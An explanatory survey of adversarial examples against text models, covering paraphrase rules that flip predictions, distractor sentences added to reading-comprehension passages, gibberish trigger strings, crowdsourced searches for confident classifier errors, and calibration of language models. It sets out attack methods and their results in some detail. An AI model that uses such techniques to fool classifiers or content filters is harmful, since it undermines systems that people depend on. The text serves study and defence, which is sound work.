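# Adversarial Examples in Natural Language and the Confident Errors of Text Models

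## Adversarial inputs, confident errors and blind spots: the basic ideas

A text model can get a sentence right and a harmless rewording of it wrong. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from BiDAF, a question-answering model. The model reads a passage about some high-profile cases that "caused increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". Asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", it correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has" is contracted to "What's", which leaves the meaning unchanged, it answers "teacher misconduct". This is wrong because the publicity did not cause the misconduct. A prediction that goes from right to wrong after a rewrite is called a flip.

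Developers can easily miss flips because they measure a model on held-out test data, which usually comes from the same source as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues note that, as a result, practitioners consistently overestimate how well their models generalise. Users then use phrasings that aren't in the dataset.

BiDAF's task is reading comprehension. The usual dataset for this task is SQuAD, which contains over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a segment of the passage (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Three other tasks recur in this literature. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a text, typically a film review, as positive or negative. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural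 language inference* (2015) introduced the standard dataset for this task, SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs according to *Semantic Matching Against a Corpus* (2018). In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. The system that Ribeiro and colleagues tested picks one of four answers.

### What makes an input adversarial

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network $f$ classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing. For an image with pixels $x$, this means finding the change $r$ that minimises $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel still in its legal range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they settled for an approximate one. The altered images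 looked just like the originals to a person, but the network labelled a whole set of them "ostrich".

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while the much smaller changes found by the search reduced it to zero.

The small size of the change is a feature of that experiment more than of the idea. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They adopt a broad one, under which it is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, however much or little it resembles a normal input. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by the researcher who coined the term, argues for the same definition and adds that an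 input still counts if the attack fails. If every adversarial example fooled the model by definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and measuring it would be pointless.

The broad definition suits text much better, because words don't vary continuously as pixel values do, and text has no real equivalent of a change too small to see. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, point out that a small change to a word's vector can produce a vector that matches no word, and that a reader will notice if the attacker swaps in a different word. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, while other one-word additions make no difference to the task. A limit on the number of edited words would therefore allow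 "not" but reject a paraphrase that changes many words and keeps the meaning.

So the natural requirement for text is that the meaning survives, whether or not the change is visible. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change a content-preserving perturbation. Their example is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture, or films it off a television screen, to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will accept this as long as they can still watch the fight. The counterpart in text is a rewrite like "What's", which Ribeiro and colleagues call a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA). A semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR) is a search-and-replace rule that produces such rewrites on many sentences. Other attacks add text instead of rewriting it. A universal trigger, for example, is a fixed string that the attacker adds to any input.

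Researchers who attack text models have to show that the altered sentence means the same as the original. Early image attacks mostly didn't need this kind of proof, because anyone can see that two pictures look identical. Whether two sentences mean the same is a matter of judgement, and if that judgement is wrong, the attack has not revealed an error in the model.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

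According to Zhang and colleagues, Jia and Liang (2017) produced the first adversarial examples for neural text models in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrase because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and automatic paraphrasers were not precise enough. Instead, they left the question unchanged and added a sentence to the end of the passage. In their best-known example, the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. With the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" added, the BiDAF model answers "Jeff Dean".

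A program drafted these sentences from the question. It replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms, replaced names and numbers with similar ones, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and the made-up answer into a statement. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The attack ran the model with each remaining sentence and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

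Adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. Human readers' scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from picking the worst result from up to five variants, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the single (non-ensemble) version of BiDAF lost about 30.

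Jia and Liang used this result to distinguish two weaknesses. A model is *oversensitive* if it changes its answer when the meaning has not changed, as happened with "What's". It is *overstable* if it treats two inputs alike when their meanings differ. In their example, an overstable model accepts either "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" or "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as an answer to a question about Tesla in 1880.

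The labels can confuse because they describe an error's cause, not how it looks from outside. In the quarterback example, BiDAF's answer changed from Elway to Dean while the correct answer stayed the same, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang call it overstability because the model did not distinguish Champ Bowl XXXIV from Super Bowl XXXIII. It also matters which of the two a developer is trying to fix, since a model could avoid oversensitivity entirely by giving the same answer to every input.

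Training BiDAF on examples of the added sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different made-up answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a particular list of fake answers, and was about as overstable as before.

### What the attacker can see

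In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and often its training data. Szegedy and colleagues used white-box attacks. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues treated all their models as black boxes.

Jia and Liang's experiments cover several intermediate levels of access to the model. Adding a random approved sentence requires no access. Picking the most damaging of several sentences takes a handful of queries. AddAny builds a string of ten words by trying replacements one position at a time, which requires reading the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. The strings are gibberish, and they cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7.

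The strings that AddAny found against single BiDAF did not transfer well to other models, though. They reduced that model's score to 4.8, but Match-LSTM, which has a different design, still scored 58.4 on them, compared with 71.4 under no attack. The grammatical sentences selected against single BiDAF hurt both models about equally, reducing their scores to 34.3 and 32.7. Intensive search may find quirks of a single network, while the grammatical sentences exploit a weakness that the models share, such as reliance on matching keywords. If so, the attacks that need the least access to a model would be the better guide to the errors that ordinary users encounter. Two architectures from 2017 are limited evidence for this explanation, but it may help in interpreting later results.

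### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each possible label $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The formula does not guarantee that $\hat p$ is a reliable estimate of the chance of being right. When it is, the model is *calibrated*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017): out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Guo and colleagues found that the deep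 networks of 2017 were markedly overconfident, although small networks from earlier decades had not been. A simple method called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number fitted on separate data, removed much of the miscalibration.

Commercial providers often restrict outside access to the probabilities of current large language models, so researchers ask the model to state how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap varied greatly with difficulty. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. On easy science questions, their stated confidence was mostly too low.

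ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored fifteen models on the squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and found five of them worse than a guesser who always says 25% on four-way questions. They also report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That contrast is thin, as the two models in question tie at 0.103, but several others combined reasonable accuracy with poor calibration.

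Newer models still have this problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7% and it settled 10.3%, which is a remarkable rate for open problems but far below the estimate.

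### Confident errors and blind spots

Put a threshold κ on confidence and every prediction falls into one of four boxes.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence above κ** | A correct answer that people can use without checking | A confident error, or "unknown unknown" |
| **Confidence below κ** | A correct answer that may get a needless check | An unsure error, or "known unknown" |

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses this vocabulary, with τ for the threshold. Unsure errors are easier to handle than confident ones, because a system can send low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model. That safeguard misses confident errors, and so does the standard way of choosing examples for human labelling, which is to pick those with the lowest model confidence.

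The choice of the threshold κ is a convention, and sometimes it doesn't separate confident errors from other errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six frontier models on questions about financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at 90 or above for all 123 answers and got 82.9% right, so any threshold up to 90 counts all its errors as confident. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. When Sánchez buried the evidence among irrelevant files, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80. That share drops to about half under a provisional regrading, because the original grader had marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.

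Calibration does not eliminate confident errors. Suppose a sentiment classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence and 50 are wrong. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, even if all 50 errors fall on sarcastic reviews and the classifier gets every sarcastic review wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrates its classifiers before looking for confident errors so that those it finds are not merely the product of inflated confidence scores.

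The sarcastic reviews in that example are a *blind spot*, a region of similar inputs on which a model systematically makes confident errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. It learns to go by colour and confidently labels every white dog a cat. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find such errors in a web-page classifier. They report "coherent areas" that the model missed, not just isolated oddities.

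Papers use these terms loosely, however. *ESCAPE* (2023) treats "blind spot" and "unknown unknown" as synonyms. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a blind spot as a coherent set of images on which the model does significantly worse than on the rest, with no mention of confidence.

Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used "blind spots" for something that may be quite different. Theirs are "pockets" of low probability close to almost every normal image, which random sampling hardly ever hits. A user might never meet one, whereas white dogs turn up in ordinary use. An attack on a text model might exploit either kind of blind spot, and we can't tell which from its success alone.

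The "What's" flip looks more like a white dog, since people often type that contraction. But the definition of a SEA requires only that the meaning stay the same and the prediction change. Neither that definition nor the formula for adversarial examples in Zhang and colleagues' survey includes confidence, although the text beside the formula says that the fooled network would be highly confident. BiDAF may have given "teacher misconduct" a high probability, or the two answers may have been so nearly tied that the contraction was just enough to change which one ranked first.

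## Finding confident errors by asking people and sampling data

Researchers were studying confident errors in text classifiers before anyone attacked such models with paraphrases. The work began with a problem in online advertising. Companies don't want their advertisements to appear beside hate speech, so a classifier scores each web page and blocks the offensive ones. When it passes a hateful page as harmless, usually nobody finds out, whereas a bank eventually learns of a fraud it missed because the customer complains.

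Checking random pages is a very slow way to find these errors, as a calculation by Attenberg and colleagues shows. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will be hateful, and the classifier will miss about one of them. The person checking will also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

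### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game called Beat the Machine. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to submit the addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained.

The game needed several redesigns. At first, players waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the designers showed them the classifier's result instantly. Players then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming the classifier was wrong. The designers responded by splitting the game into two tasks, one only for offensive pages classified as harmless and the other only for harmless pages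 classified as offensive.

Players earned one cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so an error at 75% confidence earned proportionally less than one at close to 100%, which earned the maximum. Players also earned a little when the classifier was correct but unsure.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a standard quality check, which samples equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. This check finds more errors than uniform sampling because it includes more of the pages on which the classifier is unsure. For hate speech, 27% of the game's submissions were errors, against 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The comparison somewhat favors the game, because players saw the classifier's decision and could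 discard a page before submitting it.

The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors from the sample were close to the point where the classifier would have changed its answer.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors players found had anything in common. They trained a new model on these errors alone to tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones, and it did well on player-found errors held back from training. It did poorly on the errors found by sampling, and a model trained on those did poorly on the errors players found. The researchers concluded that the game reveals systematic failures in areas that sampling does not reach.

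But some of that regularity may come from the players. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk about the project, Ipeirotis (2011) reported that people who find a weakness in the model keep probing it, and gave multilingual pornography as an example. He proposed paying less for confident errors that the researchers could already predict. According to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018), the reward in the 2015 journal version of Beat the Machine favoured errors from diverse web addresses.

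### Where natural confident errors come from

The usual explanation for these errors is a mismatch between the training data and the inputs the model later receives. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The people who collected the data may have left out some kinds of example, as with the white dogs. Or the data may once have been a fair sample, but the model is now used at a different time, in a different place or for a different task. A sentiment classifier trained on electronics reviews may learn that "lightweight" is praise, then be used on book reviews, where the word is often a criticism.

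Both causes tend to produce blind spots, since a gap in the data affects every input of the missing kind. They also explain the high confidence, because the training data contains no examples where a shortcut such as colour fails. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that models implicitly assume a "closed world" made up of the data at hand, whereas people can think of cases missing from it.

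Better data would not fix every confident error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, add that the classifier may not be expressive enough for its task. For example, a model that only counts words cannot distinguish "not good, bad" from "not bad, good", however many examples it sees.

### Choosing which predictions to check

In Beat the Machine, people do the whole search. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used an algorithm to select inputs and asked people only to label them. The algorithm treats the model as a black box and needs no access to the training data.

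The developer first picks a *critical class* $c$, for which false positives are costly, and a confidence threshold κ. The search covers only the inputs that the model assigns to $c$ with confidence above κ. An *oracle*, meaning a labeller whose answers count as correct, can check a limited number of them. Checking input $x_t$ at step $t$ has the utility

$$u(x_t) = \mathbb{1}[o(x_t) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{cost}(x_t)$$

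where $o(x_t)$ is the true label. The first term is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The second is a charge for the labeller's time. In the text experiments, the cost ran from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest, and γ was 0.2. An error in the longest review was therefore worth 0.8, while a check that found no error there lost 0.2. The aim is to maximise the total utility within the budget.

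The algorithm first sorts the inputs into groups, each with a short description built from features. For text, a description might be "contains *funny* and does not contain *plot*". Members of a good group resemble one another in their features and in the model's confidence, and differ from members of other groups. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most remaining inputs relative to a penalty for poor grouping and long descriptions, until every input has a group. The reasoning is that if a model gives similar inputs the same label with similar confidence, it probably handles them in a similar way, so if one is an error, the others are likely to be errors too.

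The second stage decides which group to sample from next. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm checks one random input from each group, and from then on picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_k N_t(k)}{N_t(i)}}$$

Here $\bar u_t(i)$ is the average utility from group $i$ so far, and $N_t(i)$ is a weighted count of the checks made there. The first term favours groups that have already yielded errors, while the second favours groups with few checks, whose average is still unreliable.

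The weights are needed because each check removes an input from its group, which changes the share of errors among those left. The weight of an old result is the number of inputs left now divided by the number left just after that check. If 40 reviews were left after an early check and 10 are left now, that check has a weight of 0.25.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on cat and dog pictures and on three text datasets, which later papers reused.

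| Texts | Task | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | Training data lacks some groups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 sentences about films | Subjective or objective | Training data lacks some groups of sentences |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive or negative | Training on electronics, testing on books |

They set κ at 0.65 and let the oracle check 20% of the inputs above it. The main results are for decision trees. To see whether the errors clustered, they measured the entropy of the errors' distribution across groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. On every dataset, this entropy was 32–37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes.

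They scored the second stage by regret, the gap between a policy's total utility and that of an ideal policy, which always picks the best group. Their bandit had the lowest regret on every dataset except the Amazon reviews, where a standard bandit method did slightly better. The two stages together beat three other ways of choosing what to check: at random, least confident predictions first, and inputs least like the training data first.

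In most of these experiments, the researchers created the blind spots by deleting groups of training examples, so it is not surprising that the resulting errors clustered. Errors also clustered in the Amazon reviews, which are better evidence about ordinary use because those errors came from moving a classifier to a new kind of product.

### Many errors or many blind spots

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' utility, the tenth error in a blind spot counts as much as the first error in a new one. Bansal and Weld object that this gives a developer a poor picture of the model's weaknesses, and that a bandit worsens the problem by returning to where it has already found errors. When they ran an ideal bandit policy on the animal pictures, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near a cage.

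Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews as positive, each with confidence 0.9, but 30 are actually negative. Ten of those are sarcastic, ten praise a novel but pan the film based on it, and ten praise the lead actor in a bad film. Two policies each check eight reviews and find six errors. One repeatedly checks sarcastic reviews, while the other spreads its checks across all three groups.

| | Concentrated policy | Spread policy |
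|---|---|---|
| Errors among sarcastic reviews | 6 | 2 |
| Errors among reviews praising the novel | 0 | 2 |
| Errors among reviews praising the actor | 0 | 2 |
| Total errors | 6 | 6 |
| Blind spots found | 1 | 3 |
| Utility by counting errors | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Utility by coverage | 9 | 27 |

The count assumes a cost of 0.5 for every review, so the total cost of eight checks is 0.8 at γ = 0.2. The policies tie on this measure, but the first leaves the developer unaware of two of the three blind spots.

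The last row uses Bansal and Weld's alternative. They assume that an error tells the developer something about similar inputs, and add up how much of the pool the known errors explain in this way:

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x, q)$$

$Q$ is the set of inputs checked, $S$ is the set of errors among them, and $c_x$ is the model's confidence on input $x$. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and for each input only the most similar known error counts. In the example, similarity is 1 within a blind spot and 0 elsewhere. The first sarcastic error therefore adds 9, because it explains ten reviews at confidence 0.9, and further sarcastic errors add nothing. An error with many similar inputs also adds more than an isolated one.

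No fast method is known for finding the best set of checks under this measure, even when the location of every error is known. Bansal and Weld use a *greedy* search, which at each step checks the input with the highest expected gain in coverage. It estimates that gain from the model's confidence and the share of errors found so far in the input's group. On the three text datasets, its coverage was 24%, 43% and 42% higher than the bandit's. But Lakkaraju and colleagues did not design their bandit for coverage, so these figures mainly show that the two measures reward different behaviour.

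Maurer and Bennette raised a more serious challenge by comparing the coverage search with the simple policy of checking the least confident predictions first, on the same four datasets. The simple policy consistently achieved higher coverage over 1,000 random samples from each dataset, the reverse of what Bansal and Weld had found. Maurer and Bennette attribute this to the simple policy finding more errors and to the formula weighting each error by the model's confidence in the inputs around it. A barely confident error can therefore score well if the model is very confident about its neighbours.

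They also question the low threshold. At a confidence of 0.65, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong 35% of the time, so an error there doesn't indicate a problem with the model. They suggest dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. In the film example, eight checks at confidence 0.9 should find 0.8 errors. Both policies find six, a ratio of 7.5. The classifier is clearly overconfident on the checked reviews, but the ratio, like a plain count, doesn't measure how many blind spots the policies found. Maurer and Bennette's own search therefore rewards very confident errors and penalizes leaving parts of the pool far from any known error.

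By this ratio, the bandit, the coverage search, the simple policy and Maurer and Bennette's search did about equally well on the two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident at fairly low confidence. On the Amazon reviews, overconfidence was worst at high confidence, and Maurer and Bennette's search was typically the most efficient. The choice of search method seems to matter most when a model is badly overconfident in its highest-confidence predictions, and a developer can't know in advance whether it is.

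### Contradicting the model's rules

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) again relied on people to imagine errors, and gave them a hint about where to look. Their method first learns short rules that approximate when the model confidently predicts the critical class. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad".

A worker then sees a real review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the model has made a confident error and the worker reports it. If it is positive, the worker tries to make it negative while obeying the rule, for instance by writing "Even the best scene in this film is dull". The edited review counts as a discovery if the model still confidently calls it positive. A worker who can't think of an edit may give up on that review.

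Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam, again after removing a cluster of examples from the training data. Total utility was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than with Lakkaraju and colleagues' method. Both the real texts and the workers' edits exposed many errors. A bandit algorithm chose which rule to show next, but choosing at random worked about as well. The rules helped greatly with the food reviews and text messages but not with the film reviews, where they were a poor guide to the model's confident predictions.

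The workers' edits test for overstability, while a rewrite like "What's" tests for oversensitivity. The edits are also adversarial examples in the broad sense, so natural errors and attacks overlap in this research. Vandenhof and Law's method collects both.

### What a pool of real inputs leaves out

The methods that only select inputs for checking need a pool of real inputs and someone to label them. Their advantage over an attack is that every error they find is on an input that somebody actually produced. How often users will meet these errors depends on how closely the pool resembles the inputs the model gets in use. Beat the Machine gives less assurance about how often users will meet its errors, because the real pages its players find may be very rare. Ipeirotis listed measuring how common they are as future work.

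Labelling by group can also miss errors that are in the pool. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, point out that the search may never focus on errors scattered thinly across many groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method can do no better than blind search if the available features do not distinguish errors from correct predictions. The text classifiers in their experiments, in Bansal and Weld's and in Vandenhof and Law's all used the words in a text but ignored their order, so the results may not carry over to models that read whole sentences.

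No selection policy can find an error on an input that is missing from the pool. Suppose a pool contains the question "What has been the result of this publicity?" but not the version with "What's". The labeller will confirm that BiDAF's answer is right, and labelling the rest of the pool won't reveal that the contraction changes the answer. A person or a program has to write the missing question to find that error.

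## Paraphrase rules that break models: Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018)

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that generates missing questions of this kind. It starts from a sentence that a model gets right, generates paraphrases and tests them on the model until the prediction changes or the remaining candidates are too poor to count as paraphrases. They ran this black-box search on BiDAF, on a system that answers questions about images and on a classifier of film reviews.

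For a model $f$, a rewrite $x'$ of a sentence $x$ is a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) when this expression equals 1:

$$\mathrm{SEA}(x,x') = \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{SemEq}(x,x') \wedge f(x)\neq f(x')\right]$$

$\mathrm{SemEq}(x,x')$ is 1 if the two sentences mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. Checking whether the prediction has changed takes one query. Most of the method deals with the much harder problem of checking whether the meaning has stayed the same.

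The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, because if two sentences mean the same thing and the model answers them differently, at least one answer should be wrong. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues kept only sentences that the model had answered correctly, so every adversary they counted was a new mistake.

### Scoring a paraphrase by translating there and back

Programs often measure the similarity of two sentences by turning each into a vector and comparing the vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues decided against this because such scores do not explicitly penalise unnatural sentences. They instead used back-translation, which produces and scores paraphrases at the same time.

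The idea is that two English sentences probably mean the same if they translate into the same French sentence. A program can therefore translate "The weather is great" into French and back, and collect the different English sentences that come out. The weakness is that anything the French sentence fails to capture is lost. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, reduced this problem by going through many translations at once. Their system translates $x$ into its $K$ most likely French versions $F_1,\dots,F_K$. It then builds the English paraphrase word by word, with this probability that the next word $y_t$ is $w$:

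$$P(y_t = w) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(F_i\mid x)\,P(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, F_i)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the words so far, and the system rescales the weights $P(F_i\mid x)$ to add up to one. More plausible translations therefore have more influence, and a single bad one does little harm. With several languages, the system averages their probabilities. The product of the word probabilities is $P(x'\mid x)$, the probability of the whole paraphrase. Clumsy English gets a low score even when its content is right, because the translation models have also learned which English sentences are normal.

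Ribeiro and colleagues used French and Portuguese. They could not compare $P(x'\mid x)$ directly between sentences, however, because all the possible paraphrases of a sentence share a total probability of one. Suppose one sentence has many good paraphrases. It comes back unchanged with probability 0.05, and a particular paraphrase has probability 0.04. Another sentence is hard to rephrase. It comes back unchanged with probability 0.5, and its best paraphrase also has probability 0.04. The raw numbers are equal, but the first paraphrase is nearly as good as the original and the second is much worse. Dividing by the probability of the unchanged sentence shows the difference:

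$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

The scores are now 0.8 and 0.08. The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more likely than the original. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) give another reason for dividing in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain text models. Long sentences inherently have lower raw probabilities than short ones, whatever the quality of the paraphrase.

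A rewrite counts as equivalent if $S(x,x')$ is at least τ. To set τ, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether pairs of sentences meant the same thing, then looked for the threshold that best separated the accepted pairs from the rejected ones. They did this by minimising the entropy of the groups above and below the threshold, which is low when one group contains almost only accepted pairs and the other almost only rejected pairs.

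The resulting threshold was τ = 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be up to 1,250 times less likely than the original sentence and still count as equivalent. Madsen and colleagues give the threshold as 0.8, which is a thousand times stricter and would exclude any paraphrase less than 80% as likely as the original.

When asked "What color is the tray?" about an image, the model correctly answers "pink". It switches to "green" for each of four rewrites, listed from highest to lowest score: "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" The first two mean the same as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the third close enough to be useful, but the fourth is ungrammatical.

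There was reason to expect some bad rewrites to score well. When Mallinson and colleagues compared their system's probabilities with human ratings of paraphrases, the best correlation was 0.53, higher than an older method's 0.41 but far from perfect agreement. Mallinson's translation models were also trained on more data, between 4.2 and 39 million sentence pairs per language, while Ribeiro and colleagues had two million for Portuguese and one million for French.

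### From single rewrites to rules

Developers have little time to read thousands of individual adversaries and may not see what the examples have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore generalized them into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). A rule $r = (a \rightarrow c)$ replaces the first occurrence of $a$ in a sentence with $c$. For example, (movie → film) turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!"

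The program extracts rules from an adversary by finding the shortest stretch of text that differs from the original. If "What color is it?" has become "Which color is it?", the rule is (What → Which). The program also proposes rules that include a neighbouring word, such as (What color → Which color), and rules that replace words with their part of speech, such as (What NOUN → Which NOUN). This last rule applies to any noun after "What", as in "What animal".

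The next step removes rules that often change the meaning. A rule $r$ stays only if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{SemEq}(x, r(x))\right] \geq 1-\delta$$

with δ = 0.1, so at least 90% of its rewrites must pass the similarity threshold. The bare rule (What → Which) fails because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" With a noun after it, "Which" is usually fine.

Many of the remaining rules overlap. If a person is willing to read at most $B$ rules, the program looks for the set $R$ that achieves

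$$\max_{|R|\leq B}\; \sum_{x} \max_{r\in R}\; S(x,r(x))\,\mathrm{SEA}(x,r(x))$$

A rule receives the similarity score of each rewrite that flips a prediction, but only the highest score for each sentence counts. As with Bansal and Weld's coverage measure, finding the same weakness twice adds little or nothing to the total.

Suppose a model answers nine questions correctly, three rules flip some of the answers, and every rewrite has a similarity score of 0.5. A developer has time to read two rules.

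| Rule | Questions it flips | Value alone | Value added after the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is → What's | 1 to 6 | 3.0 | Already chosen |
| What is the → What's the | 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| color → colour | 7 to 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The program chooses rules greedily, always taking the one that adds the most value. It picks (What is → What's) and then (color → colour), which together cover all nine questions for a total value of 4.5. Choosing the two rules with the most flips would instead give the developer both contraction rules, which together cover only six questions. The longer contraction rule adds nothing because it produces the same rewrites as the shorter one on questions 1 to 5.

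Nobody knows a fast way to find the best set in general, but the greedy set always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The best set has at most $B$ rules, and adding all of them to the current selection would close the gap to the best possible value. At least one of them must therefore close at least $1/B$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy step does at least as well. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction $(1-1/B)^B$ of the best value, and this fraction is always less than $1/e$.

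Finally, a person reads the chosen rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

### The rules that flipped predictions

The table below shows some of the rules. The last column gives the share of correct predictions on the validation data that became wrong.

| Model | Rule | Example after the rewrite | Prediction | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | What + verb → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales | 2% |
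| BiDAF | What + noun → Which + noun | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal → wool | 1% |
| Image questions | Who or what + verb → contraction | What's been cut? | Cake → Pizza | 3.3% |
| Image questions | What + noun → Which + noun | Which color is the jet? | Gray → White | 3.9% |
| Image questions | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | Pink → Green | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | This is not film making. | Negative → Positive | 2% |
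| Film reviews | film → movie | Excellent movie. | Positive → Negative | 1% |
| Film reviews | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary. | Positive → Negative | 4% |

Doubling the question mark changed 202 of BiDAF's correct answers, or 3%, to wrong ones. BiDAF answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but with a second question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". Putting "So" in front of a question, as people do in conversation, made 2% of its correct answers wrong.

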